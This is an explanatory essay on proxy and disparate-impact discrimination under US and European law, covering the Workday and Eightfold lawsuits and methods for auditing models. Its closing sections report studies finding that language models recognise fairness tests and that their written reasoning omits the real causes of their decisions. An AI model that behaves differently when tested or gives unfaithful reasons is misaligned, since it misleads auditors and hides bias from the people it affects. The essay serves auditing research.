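The change has gone furthest in federally funded programmes, which Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers. On 10 December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed the parts of its Title VI regulations that prohibited practices with a discriminatory effect. The Department of Commerce has issued a matching rule, and Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports a similar step by the Department of Transportation. The Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs couldn't enforce such regulations, so when an agency removes its rule, people affected by the programmes it funds can't bring the same disparate-impact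 claim themselves.

The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on 9 June 2026 at the request of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, the employment discrimination statute. Zheliabovskii (2026) points out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the opinion doesn't change the statute or stop private suits. By October, the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawing them would remove a familiar benchmark, the four-fifths rule, but courts could still consider the same statistics.

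HUD's changes to its Fair Housing Act rules have been slower. In January, HUD (2026) proposed removing its disparate-impact regulations and leaving the courts to interpret the Act. It still described this as a proposal in August, when it also proposed removing similar provisions from its Title VI rules. Even a final rule would leave *Inclusive Communities* in place. But as Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, courts would no longer have HUD's test to guide them.

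The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lending, has gone further. Its new rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise disparate impact, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Lenders still can't use a neutral criterion as an intentional proxy, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* notes. That leaves open what happens when a credit model finds a proxy that nobody at the lender intended to use.

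The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) explains the change mainly through the wording of the statutes. Title VII forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" employees, and the Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. Both phrases refer to effects, whereas the credit statute only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected attributes.

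Opponents point out that *Inclusive Communities* also allowed disparate-impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that contains no such phrase. The credit statute requires courts to consider whether a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which suggests that some violations aren't. A 1976 Senate report also named *Griggs* as a guide to the statute. The CFPB answers that the Fair Housing Act section has other wording that points to disparate impact, that intent comes in degrees, and that a committee report can't override the text.

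The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute allows disparate-impact claims. According to the CFPB, two appeals courts have found that it does and two have assumed so without deciding. Rouzer (2026), writing for one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued over the rule on 29 October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes their suit as the second challenge.

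The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. But on 17 September, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance saying that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable and that their offices will keep enforcing them. The guidance covers housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). State statutes can also provide claims that don't depend on federal policy.

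Private suits can't fully replace federal enforcement. An agency can investigate a company before it knows which practice is at fault, and can examine many decisions at once. A rejected tenant may never learn that a model was involved, and will struggle to pay for an expert to test it.

### The case for and against disparate impact

Critics mainly object that disparate impact encourages the discrimination it is meant to prevent. They often cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of promotion exams for firefighters because white candidates had done better than others and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. An employer worried about both kinds of claim may decide that it is safest to balance its workforce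 by race.

Critics also say the law makes almost every decision suspect, because nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 19 to 34 "essential" pieces of documentation in the existing guidelines for each type of validation study. The CFPB worries that lenders who can't predict how a new method will affect each group will avoid it, even if it could widen access to credit.

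Supporters answer that the law requires a justification rather than equal results. An employer can keep a practice with a large disparity if it is necessary and nothing better is available. Opponents of the credit rule told the CFPB that it had given no examples of lenders considering protected attributes to avoid liability. They also argued that loans differ from promotions, because lending to one qualified person needn't mean refusing another.

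The other main argument for disparate impact is that intent is hard to prove. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court said disparate-impact claims can reveal "unconscious prejudices and disguised animus". They can also reach practices that nobody meant to be discriminatory, and model-chosen proxies often fall into this group. If the only purpose of disparate impact were to detect hidden intent, as the Office of Legal Counsel proposes, a developer who could show that the model used zone without being told to would have a strong defence.

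The objection about racial balancing is persuasive when an employer discards a good test because of who passed. It is much weaker for the zone shortlist, where the alternative predicts late payment better and takes no account of group. But even this change could carry some legal risk, because the Office of Legal Counsel says that adopting a neutral measure to alter the racial balance is intentional discrimination. A landlord who switches to income stability after an audit would therefore be wise to record that it also predicts late payment better. Employers already face this difficulty. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the June opinion complicates decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

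## Who is liable, and what state and European rules add

Suppose the letting agent types "shortlist reliable tenants" into a software vendor's model, the model ranks applicants by zone, and the landlord's company acts on the list. The agent, the vendor and the company all contributed to the result, though none of them chose zone as a criterion.

Under US housing law, it is fairly clear that both the agent and the landlord can be liable. The Fair Housing Act applies to individuals as well as companies, so a rejected applicant could sue the agent. In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a company is also liable for its agents' discrimination under ordinary liability rules. In hiring, most federal appeals courts don't hold individual managers liable under Title VII, so the applicant would sue the employer. The employer can't avoid liability by pointing out that a vendor designed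 the software, because the employer used it to select people.

The vendor's liability is less clear. Title VII covers employers, employment agencies and unions, and a company that sells software to employers isn't obviously any of these.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's recruiting software, and that all of them rejected him. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that some rejections allegedly came within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs argue could have indicated his race.

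The college could well have done so, but that doesn't show whether a tool would favour or disfavour the candidate. The language models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured candidates with links to Howard and Morehouse. Workday's tools are different systems, so that result doesn't rule out discrimination by them.

The run of rejections is also hard to interpret. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. At that rate, someone who applied 100 times would expect seven or eight offers. But the average combines jobs that almost any applicant can get with jobs that attract hundreds of applicants, and it doesn't show whether the odds differ by race or age.

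The court dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because Mobley hadn't alleged enough to show that Workday was an employment agency, according to the law firm Proskauer. Mobley then argued that Workday was an agent of the employers that used its software.

Before ruling on this, the court asked the parties whether anybody would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a service that rejected everyone who had attended a historically Black college (quoted by Epstein Becker Green, another law firm). An employer that bought the service without knowing this might lack discriminatory intent, and the vendor might fall outside the law altogether.

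In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin accepted the agency theory. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that a vendor can be liable if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting candidates. Lin was deciding only whether Mobley would have a valid claim if the allegations were true. The disparate-impact claims passed that test, but the intentional-discrimination claims did not.

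Lin restated a limit on the theory in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). If an employer chose all the criteria and Workday's software merely applied them, Workday would be "no different from an excel spreadsheet" that the employer used to sort people by age, and would not be liable as an agent. Workday may be liable when its own AI scores, sorts, ranks or screens applicants.

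That order, from 16 May 2025, also let Mobley pursue the age claim for a nationwide collective that other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Workday had objected that employers can switch its AI features on or off and that the effects would vary between them. Lin held that the applicants all share the question of whether the AI system has a disparate impact on older applicants. Applicants who only want the practice stopped don't need to show that they would have got the job, because having to compete on unequal terms is itself an injury. The standard at this stage was low, and the order's main effect was that the court would notify people who might want to join.

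Workday also said there was no way to determine applicants' ages. Lin replied that graduation year or work experience would often be available as a proxy for age. The court could therefore identify older applicants from the same fields that might allow a model to score them lower.

### The rulings of 2026

In March 2026, Lin ruled that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reports. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

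Workday won two rulings on evidence. On 29 May, a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the company's bias-testing data because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, which belongs to the employers (Strydom, 2026, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*). Anyone trying to prove that a vendor's model relies on a proxy would want both sets of data.

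On 22 June, Lin allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act to proceed, even though some of the plaintiffs live elsewhere. Workday is headquartered in California, and the plaintiffs allege that it designs and runs the tools there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin relied on *Raines*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision. Under *Raines*, an agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity, so the plaintiffs don't have to show first that each employer is liable.

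The same ruling let a disability claim about proxies proceed. One plaintiff, Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that hiring tools can infer illness from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". Even if the tools don't receive protected traits as inputs, they could still infer them from other data. The hospital system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was biased against Black patients even though it didn't receive patients' race.

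In September, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

- For most people in the collective, there is no evidence that Workday's AI ever scored them.
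- Two different companies built the three disputed features, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.
- Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

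The last argument is weaker than it looks, because most applications fail whether or not an employer uses AI. Applicants would report many rejections from both sets of employers even if the tools were biased. A more useful comparison is whether the gap in success rates between older and younger applicants is larger at employers that have the features on. The lack of age data hurts the plaintiffs more than the last argument does, because they can't make that comparison without ages or a good substitute.

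The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate against anyone.

### Who chose the criterion when the request was vague?

Lin's comparison with a spreadsheet works best when an employer gives precise instructions. An employer that tells the software to reject anyone without a forklift licence has chosen the criterion, while an employer that asks for "a strong culture fit" relies on the software to interpret the phrase. On Lin's reasoning, a vaguer request leaves more of the decision to the vendor's AI, which strengthens the case for holding the vendor liable.

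This doesn't help the employer much, because it still used the results and could have asked for something more specific. Strydom takes the rulings to mean that employers should be able to show which AI features they turned on, which criteria they set and why.

The case is harder when a recruiter pastes 50 résumés into a general-purpose chatbot. Workday sells its tools for recruiting, so its customers plausibly delegated part of their hiring to it. A chatbot's developer could argue that it never agreed to screen anybody's applicants and didn't know it was doing so. But the chatbot would be performing the same function as Workday's tools, and that function was central to Lin's ruling. The *Mobley* decisions don't settle whether the function matters more than the developer's lack of agreement and knowledge.

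### *Kistler v. Eightfold* and the right to see a score

Another lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, does not depend on proving discrimination. Eightfold AI sells software that scores job candidates. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, describes the case as a test of whether such scores trigger duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

That Act covers companies that assemble information about people and supply reports for decisions about employment, insurance and other matters, as well as credit. An employer that wants such a report must tell the applicant and get written permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer must give them a copy, and they can dispute anything inaccurate.

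If an AI score counts as a report of this kind, applicants could find out that a score exists and challenge the information behind it without having to show that it disadvantaged a protected group. Knowing about the score would help with one of the main obstacles in *Mobley*, which is that applicants can't easily tell whether the software scored them. The theory is still an allegation about how the Act applies to Eightfold.

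Credit-reporting law offers less protection against a proxy based on correct data. Tenant-screening reports already come under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so a landlord who rejects someone because of one must give them notice. But an applicant who objects to what the system infers from their address has no error to dispute if the report correctly records that they live in the South zone.

### State rules that name proxies

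Some state discrimination laws explicitly address proxies. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, to bar employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected classes and from using "zip codes as a proxy for protected classes".

California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, are broader. They define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act". Employers may not use an automated system or selection criterion, including a proxy, that discriminates on a protected basis, although the usual defences still apply. The regulations also treat a company that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent, including when it uses an automated system.

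In California, whether an employer tested for bias is relevant to both the claim and the defence. A court can consider the quality of the tests, how recent they were, their results, and the employer's response. This complicates the strategy that worked for Workday in May. A company can try to keep its tests privileged, but it can't easily cite them in its defence while refusing to show them to the other side.

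Neither rule covers tenants. But suppose the 1,000 people in the tenant example are applying for warehouse jobs in Illinois, "late" means late for work, and the employer's system shortlists everyone in the North. If zone is a zip code, the employer will argue that it is a proxy for reliability, which the statute allows. The applicants will answer that it predicts lateness only because it sorts people by group. The statute doesn't define "proxy", so a court would have to decide whether the clause requires intent to use zip code as a stand-in for group. If intent isn't required, and the court adopts something like Prince and Schwarcz's definition, the employer loses.

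The ban on discriminatory effects gives the applicants another argument, since a far smaller share of group B makes the shortlist. It would still apply if the developer replaced zip code with choice of supermarket, which the zip-code clause doesn't mention.

California's definition of a proxy would probably cover both inputs. In the example, zone and supermarket each have a correlation of 0.6 with group, while income stability has a correlation of only about 0.22. The regulations don't say what counts as "closely" correlated, but zone is more likely than income stability to meet any sensible threshold. Even if zone is a proxy, the employer could try to justify using it, but would struggle if it already had a better measure on file.

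Connecticut employers have been unable to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026, as Mills reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026). This rule addresses the excuse that nobody at the company chose the proxy, but a court must still decide whether the proxy was discriminatory.

Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In August 2025, after failing to agree on a rewrite, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. Businesses have therefore had to plan while the law's content and start date were both in dispute.

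The federal government has tried to stop states from making such rules. An executive order of December 2025 criticised Colorado's law by name and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Overriding a state statute would take an Act of Congress or a court ruling, so the order can't do it alone. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. California's rules may be harder to displace than a law written only for AI, because they apply a general discrimination statute that also covers decisions made by people.

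### When a proxy counts as direct discrimination in Europe

In European law, direct and indirect discrimination roughly correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact. A business can justify indirect discrimination if it has a legitimate aim and its means are appropriate and necessary, but it generally can't justify direct discrimination. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice ruled against using sex to set insurance premiums, even though sex helps to predict claims.

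Neither direct nor indirect discrimination requires intent under European law. Weerts and colleagues argue that this makes direct discrimination more important for AI than American writers tend to assume. In the United States, a proxy that nobody chose for its link to a protected group will usually fall under disparate impact. In Europe, using certain proxies is direct discrimination regardless of intent, because courts regard them as inextricably linked to the protected attribute.

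The case British judges cite most often is *James v Eastleigh* (1990). A council let people swim free at its pool once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so men aged 60 to 64 had to pay when women of the same age didn't. Although the rule didn't mention sex and most men were unaffected, everyone who lost out because of the difference was a man, so the House of Lords held that it was direct sex discrimination.

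British courts have drawn a test of exact correspondence from such cases, under which everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected attribute, though not everyone with the attribute needs to be disadvantaged. The Court of Justice has been less strict and less consistent.

| Criterion | Attribute | Inextricably linked? |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy (*Dekker*, 1990) | Sex | Yes |
| Marriage, where same-sex couples can't marry (*Maruko*, 2008) | Sexual orientation | Yes |
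| Wearing large religious, political or philosophical signs at work (*WABE*, 2021) | Religion | Probably |
| Wearing any visible sign of this kind (*WABE*, 2021) | Religion | No |
| Country of birth (*Jyske Finans*, 2017) | Ethnic origin | No |

A ban on wearing large signs would not be direct discrimination under the British test, because it also affects people who wear large political badges. But the Court of Justice thought it could be direct discrimination, because people whose religion requires a head covering cannot obey it.

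Weerts and colleagues suggest that a "but for" question explains most of these results. A woman would not be pregnant but for her sex, and a couple barred from marrying could say that they would be married but for their sexual orientation. But no country has only one ethnic origin, so a person's birthplace doesn't follow from their ethnicity. On this reading, direct discrimination requires a deterministic link, while a statistical link is enough for indirect discrimination. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that no court has said so explicitly.

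The census data they examined shows the difference. Nearly everyone recorded as "wife" is female because the word means a married woman. The match is even closer for the 23 people born in Laos, who are all in the category "Asian-Pac-Islander". But 23 people are too few to rely on, and nothing about that category determines that someone was born in Laos. A credit model that marked down wives would carry a much greater legal risk of direct discrimination than one that marked down people born in Laos.

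Inputs can also be inextricably linked to a protected characteristic in combination. Weerts and colleagues imagine a school that once admitted only boys and later became mixed. Neither attendance nor age alone identifies someone's sex, but anyone who attended and is above a certain age must be male. A model might find many such combinations without anybody noticing, and it is unclear how complicated a combination courts would accept as inextricably linked.

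The claimant must also show that the proxy significantly influenced the decision. It needn't be the main reason, but it must be more than part of the background. In one British case, a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that this wouldn't have happened if she had been a man. The tribunal rejected her claim because the reason for her dismissal was the end of the relationship, not her sex.

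If the claimant proves both the link and the influence, the business generally cannot defend the proxy by explaining why it was useful. This argument is powerful but covers a narrow set of proxies, mostly those a lawyer could identify by thinking about what a word means or how a rule works. Machine learning more often produces proxies that identify a group with 80% or 95% accuracy for reasons nobody has worked out, and these will usually still fall under the rules on indirect discrimination.

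### The tenant shortlist under European law

If groups A and B are ethnic groups, the EU's Race Equality Directive applies, because it covers housing offered to the public. A person's zone is not inextricably linked to their group, since members of both groups live in each zone. The same is true of zone and supermarket combined, because every combination includes some members of each group.

The shortlist is therefore more likely to be indirect discrimination, and the landlord would have to justify it. Getting the rent on time is a legitimate aim, and using zone helps somewhat. But zone isn't necessary if the file records who has a stable income. Without that record, a court would have to decide whether lowering the late rate by three percentage points can justify turning away 80% of group B. This test is considerably more demanding than the standard the Office of Legal Counsel prefers in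 the United States.

The landlord's reasons could still make it direct discrimination. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company in Bulgaria had put its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district and at normal height elsewhere, because it suspected residents of tampering. The Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept the practice for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most people there. A landlord who kept using zone because it sorts applicants by group would face the same argument.

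The woman who complained in *CHEZ* ran a shop in the district but was not Roma. The court held that she could rely on the Directive because the practice harmed her along with her neighbours. The 100 members of group A who live in the South might therefore have a claim too.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act adds to these rules by placing duties on companies that make or use "high-risk" AI systems, which include tools for filtering job applications and assessing creditworthiness. It doesn't define proxy discrimination, and its high-risk list has no separate entry for choosing private tenants. But a tool that predicts whether tenants will pay might count as high-risk, because the Act's preamble gives the effect of credit scores on access to housing as one reason for the credit scoring rules.

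The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. The provider must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Another duty, which applies directly to vague requests, is to formulate assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". A vendor that trains a model on late payments and sells it as a measure of reliability would have to record its assumption that late payments indicate reliability, and a regulator could question it.

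The employer or lender that uses the system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and tell applicants that it is in use. Someone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation could help an applicant discover that zone counted against them, but they would still need discrimination law to challenge it.

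The Act originally scheduled these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. An applicant rejected in 2026 therefore can't assume that the duties already applied.

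## How to detect that a proxy is at work

Few of these rules help an applicant who can't show that a proxy affected the decision. The evidence could come from the data a system receives, the decisions it makes, the reasons it gives or, with access to the model, the numbers it computes internally. The input data can only show proxy capacity, meaning what a system could infer about people. To establish proxy use, an investigator has to look at what the system does with the data.

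### Checking the inputs

Lenders often screen the fields in their models by measuring how strongly each one correlates with a protected attribute. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test that instead flags a field if any region of its values concentrates members of one group. A region can be a single value, such as one postcode, or a range, such as the lowest tenth of incomes. If *Z* = 1 means that someone belongs to the group, the test flags a field *X* when, for at least one region *R*,

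*P*(*Z* = 1 | *X* in *R*) ≥ *T*.

The threshold *T* has to depend on the size of the group. Suppose it were always 95%. For a group that makes up half the population, a region would have to raise the odds of membership 19-fold to reach it. For a group that makes up 3%, the region would have to raise them about 614-fold, so the test would miss fields that reveal a lot about small minorities. Sharma therefore fixes the strength of the evidence, *B*, which is how many times more common the region is among members of the group than among everyone else. If the group's share of the population is *π*, the threshold is

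*T* = *Bπ* / (1 − *π* + *Bπ*).

In the tenant example, group B makes up half of the applicants, so *π* is 0.5. If the agent requires a *B* of 4, the threshold is

*T* = (4 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5 + 4 × 0.5) = 2 / 2.5 = 0.8.

Of the 500 applicants in the South, 400 belong to group B, a share of exactly 0.8, so the test flags zone. It doesn't flag income stability, because group B makes up only two-thirds of the applicants with unstable incomes.

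A slightly different choice of *B* would clear zone too, since a *B* of 5 raises the threshold to 0.83. Sharma uses 19 in one demonstration and 3 in another, and suggests that companies calibrate *B* against fields that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores. This gives the company doing the testing a lot of discretion, and a lender has an interest in a threshold that clears its most useful fields. Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

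### Why an average can miss a proxy

Suppose ten of the 1,000 applicants give the same hostel as their last address, and all ten belong to group B. The correlation between the hostel and group is only about 0.1, because the field barely helps predict the group of the other 990 people. Income stability has a correlation of about 0.22 with group, although neither of its values comes close to identifying anyone's group. A screen based on correlation would therefore treat income stability as the bigger concern, even though a model could use the hostel to turn away ten members of group B and nobody else.

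Sharma demonstrates the problem with 10,000 simulated records in which the group makes up 20% of the population. The table shows three fields, each with at least one region that reveals a lot about group membership.

| How the field relates to the group | Highest group share in any region | Correlation with the group |
|---|---|---|
| Membership rises steadily with the value | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Membership jumps within one range of values | 0.91 | 0.02 |
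| One rare value, held by 1% of people, signals membership | 0.92 | 0.19 |

The same thing happens in the census data that Weerts and colleagues examined. "United States" as a country of birth has a stronger average association with the Asian-Pacific Islander category than "China", "India" or "Vietnam" does, because so few people in the data were born in those three countries. Sharma's test flags those three countries.

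Searching for the most revealing region will flag fields by chance, because very small regions can have extreme group shares. A region with one person, for example, always has a share of 0% or 100%. Sharma recommends calculating a confidence interval for each region's share and correcting for the number of regions examined. The hostel, with ten people, is close to the smallest region such a test can support.

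The test also needs to know who belongs to the group, and lenders usually don't. They often estimate race from surnames and addresses, and errors in these estimates make every region look more like the average. If an estimate gives each member of group B a score of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1, the South appears to be

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

group B, and zone falls below the threshold. Sharma corrects for this by lowering the threshold by the same amount. The correction fails, however, when the estimate uses the field under test. A landlord who guesses applicants' race from their addresses can't then use those guesses to test whether address is a proxy for race.

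The test is also limited because it examines one field at a time. With a *B* of 10, the threshold in the tenant example is about 0.91, so zone and choice of supermarket both pass with 0.8. Yet 94% of applicants who live in the South and don't use the chain belong to group B. Sharma acknowledges that several fields can each pass and still reveal the group together, and argues that lenders also need to check for disparate impact. Testing every combination wouldn't be realistic in a file with hundreds of fields.

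A language model's input is text rather than a set of fields, so Sharma suggests training a classifier to estimate the group from the text, much as Isley and colleagues identified applicants' gender from their applications. Asking a model to guess the group isn't enough, because it may guess without evidence. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, that contained no demographic clues, and asked them to infer the writer's gender, race and other attributes. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Because the researchers had removed the clues, the experiment measures how willing models are to guess, not how much the text reveals.

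### Setting the proxy to a different value

Comparing how often each group succeeds doesn't show what a decision depended on. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) discusses admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjusting for department, their admission rate was slightly higher than men's. Whether this settles the question of discrimination depends on whether department choice is an acceptable reason for the difference, which the figures can't show.

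Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that two different causal explanations can produce identical data. In one, a protected attribute influences the decision in a way people would accept, and in the other it doesn't. No statistic calculated from the records alone can always tell them apart.

Their own criterion for proxy discrimination asks what would happen if someone intervened. Let *R* be the decision and *P* the proxy. A system shows no proxy discrimination based on *P* if, for every pair of values *p* and *p′*,

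*P*(*R* | do(*P* = *p*)) = *P*(*R* | do(*P* = *p′*)).

The expression do(*P* = *p*) means setting the proxy to *p* for everybody and letting any consequences follow. The system passes if the distribution of decisions is the same whichever value the proxy is set to. The agent's shortlist fails as badly as possible, because moving all the applicants to the North would put them all on the shortlist, and moving them all to the South would leave it empty.

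The criterion applies to a proxy instead of the protected attribute because anybody can change a name or an address on a form. No experiment could change a person's race, and it is hard to say what such a change would mean.

Deleting a proxy can make a system fail a test it used to pass, because the intervention includes its consequences. The system described earlier takes one point off for living in the South but adds one for a longer record with a single landlord, which tenants there tend to have. It passes because the two effects cancel out. If the developer deletes zone from the file, only the added point remains, and the score depends on where people live even though the file no longer records it.

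The criterion covers only the proxies that someone thinks to name. In the example, people's choice of supermarket depends on their group and not on where they live. If the developer deletes zone and the system starts using supermarket instead, moving an applicant to another zone doesn't change the system's decision. The system then passes the test for zone but still shortlists 80% of group A and 20% of group B. An investigator would have to apply the criterion to supermarket as well.

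### Paired tests and where they fail

A paired test submits the same rental application twice with one detail changed, such as the applicant's address, to approximate what would happen if the applicant lived elsewhere. Outside researchers rely on it heavily because it needs no access to the model or its training data. But the rest of the application stays the same, so the test misses any indirect effect through other fields.

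Which detail a test changes matters more than how many pairs it uses. Many audits of hiring models change the applicant's name, but such a test would detect nothing wrong with the agent's shortlist, because the agent never uses names. Changing the address would reverse the decision every time.

A changed detail can also signal more than the investigator intended. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) note in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that names carry associations with social class that their design can't separate from race. If a model scores one name lower, the test shows that the name mattered but not which association was responsible.

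Recent models often recognise that someone is testing them. Vohra and Ravikiran asked five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to rank sets of four applications for jobs, loans or emergency care. When the applications were identical except for names suggesting different races, the models ranked them equal every time. They also tied every set in which only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed. When asked what the request was for, they described both kinds of set as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The instructions also allowed ties, so we can't tell from these results whether a model has no preference, has noticed the test or is simply giving the sensible answer to a question about otherwise identical applications.

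To hide the test, the researchers gave the four applicants files of different quality. They balanced the sets so that each race appeared equally often with strong and weak files, and measured the effect of race across many sets. With this design, the models' output identified the task as a fairness test, unprompted, only 2% of the time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups, across three tasks and three question formats, showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions. In standardised terms, this was about twice the largest demographic effect on the same ranking, although chance could explain the difference between the two effects.

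A result like this is useful only if the test could have found a problem. Vohra and Ravikiran checked by adding artificial gaps to the triage rankings. When they added a gap of 0.50 positions, the analysis recovered 0.48. When they added 0.10, it recovered 0.08, but the interval included zero, so the test could have missed a small preference. They also report an error in their own work. Changing the wording of the request seemed to lower Black applicants' scores by 0.32 points, but the two groups had seen different applications. The gap fell to 0.01 when the researchers compared the same ones.

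Even a sound paired test shows only how a model behaved on the date it was run. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models from five providers whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the test over 13 months. A year later, two of the four models in the first round had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth still had the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

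Every model, including the replacements, gave more money to founders from elite universities in every round, but the size of the advantage varied. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Facchini's results suggest that an employer who relies on an old audit may correctly identify which candidates a model favours but misjudge by how much. The audited model may also no longer exist.

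### Comparing the reasons with the decisions

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it takes much less work than running thousands of paired tests, but it can mislead. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model picked the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* from a list and wrote that the show had been a big hit. It picked the show in 30 out of 30 responses when the show was first in the list, but in only four when it was last. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews many such cases and concludes that the written reasoning often justifies an answer after the fact and leaves out its real causes.

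Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search for these omissions. It looks for details that change a model's decisions but that the model doesn't give as a reason, and it works as follows:

1. The program sorts the applications into ten clusters and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications, but not the decisions about them, and suggests concepts that might matter, such as gender or a formal writing style.
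2. For each concept, a language model writes two versions of an application, one that strengthens the concept and one that removes or reverses it. Another check discards concepts whose versions also differ in other ways. It removed 42% of them.
3. The program discards any concept that the model under test already cites as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary responses.
4. The model under test decides on both versions of each remaining application, starting with a small sample that doubles at each stage. The program stops early if the evidence is already strong or an effect looks very unlikely to emerge.
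5. A statistical test checks whether the decisions flip more often in one direction than in the other.
6. The program reads the reasoning behind the flipped decisions, and keeps the concept only if the model cites it in 30% of them or fewer.

The fifth step uses McNemar's test, which ignores every applicant who gets the same answer twice. Let *b* be the number of people the model accepts only in the first version and *c* the number it accepts only in the second. If the concept made no difference, *b* and *c* should be about equal. In its common form, the test calculates

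*χ*² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

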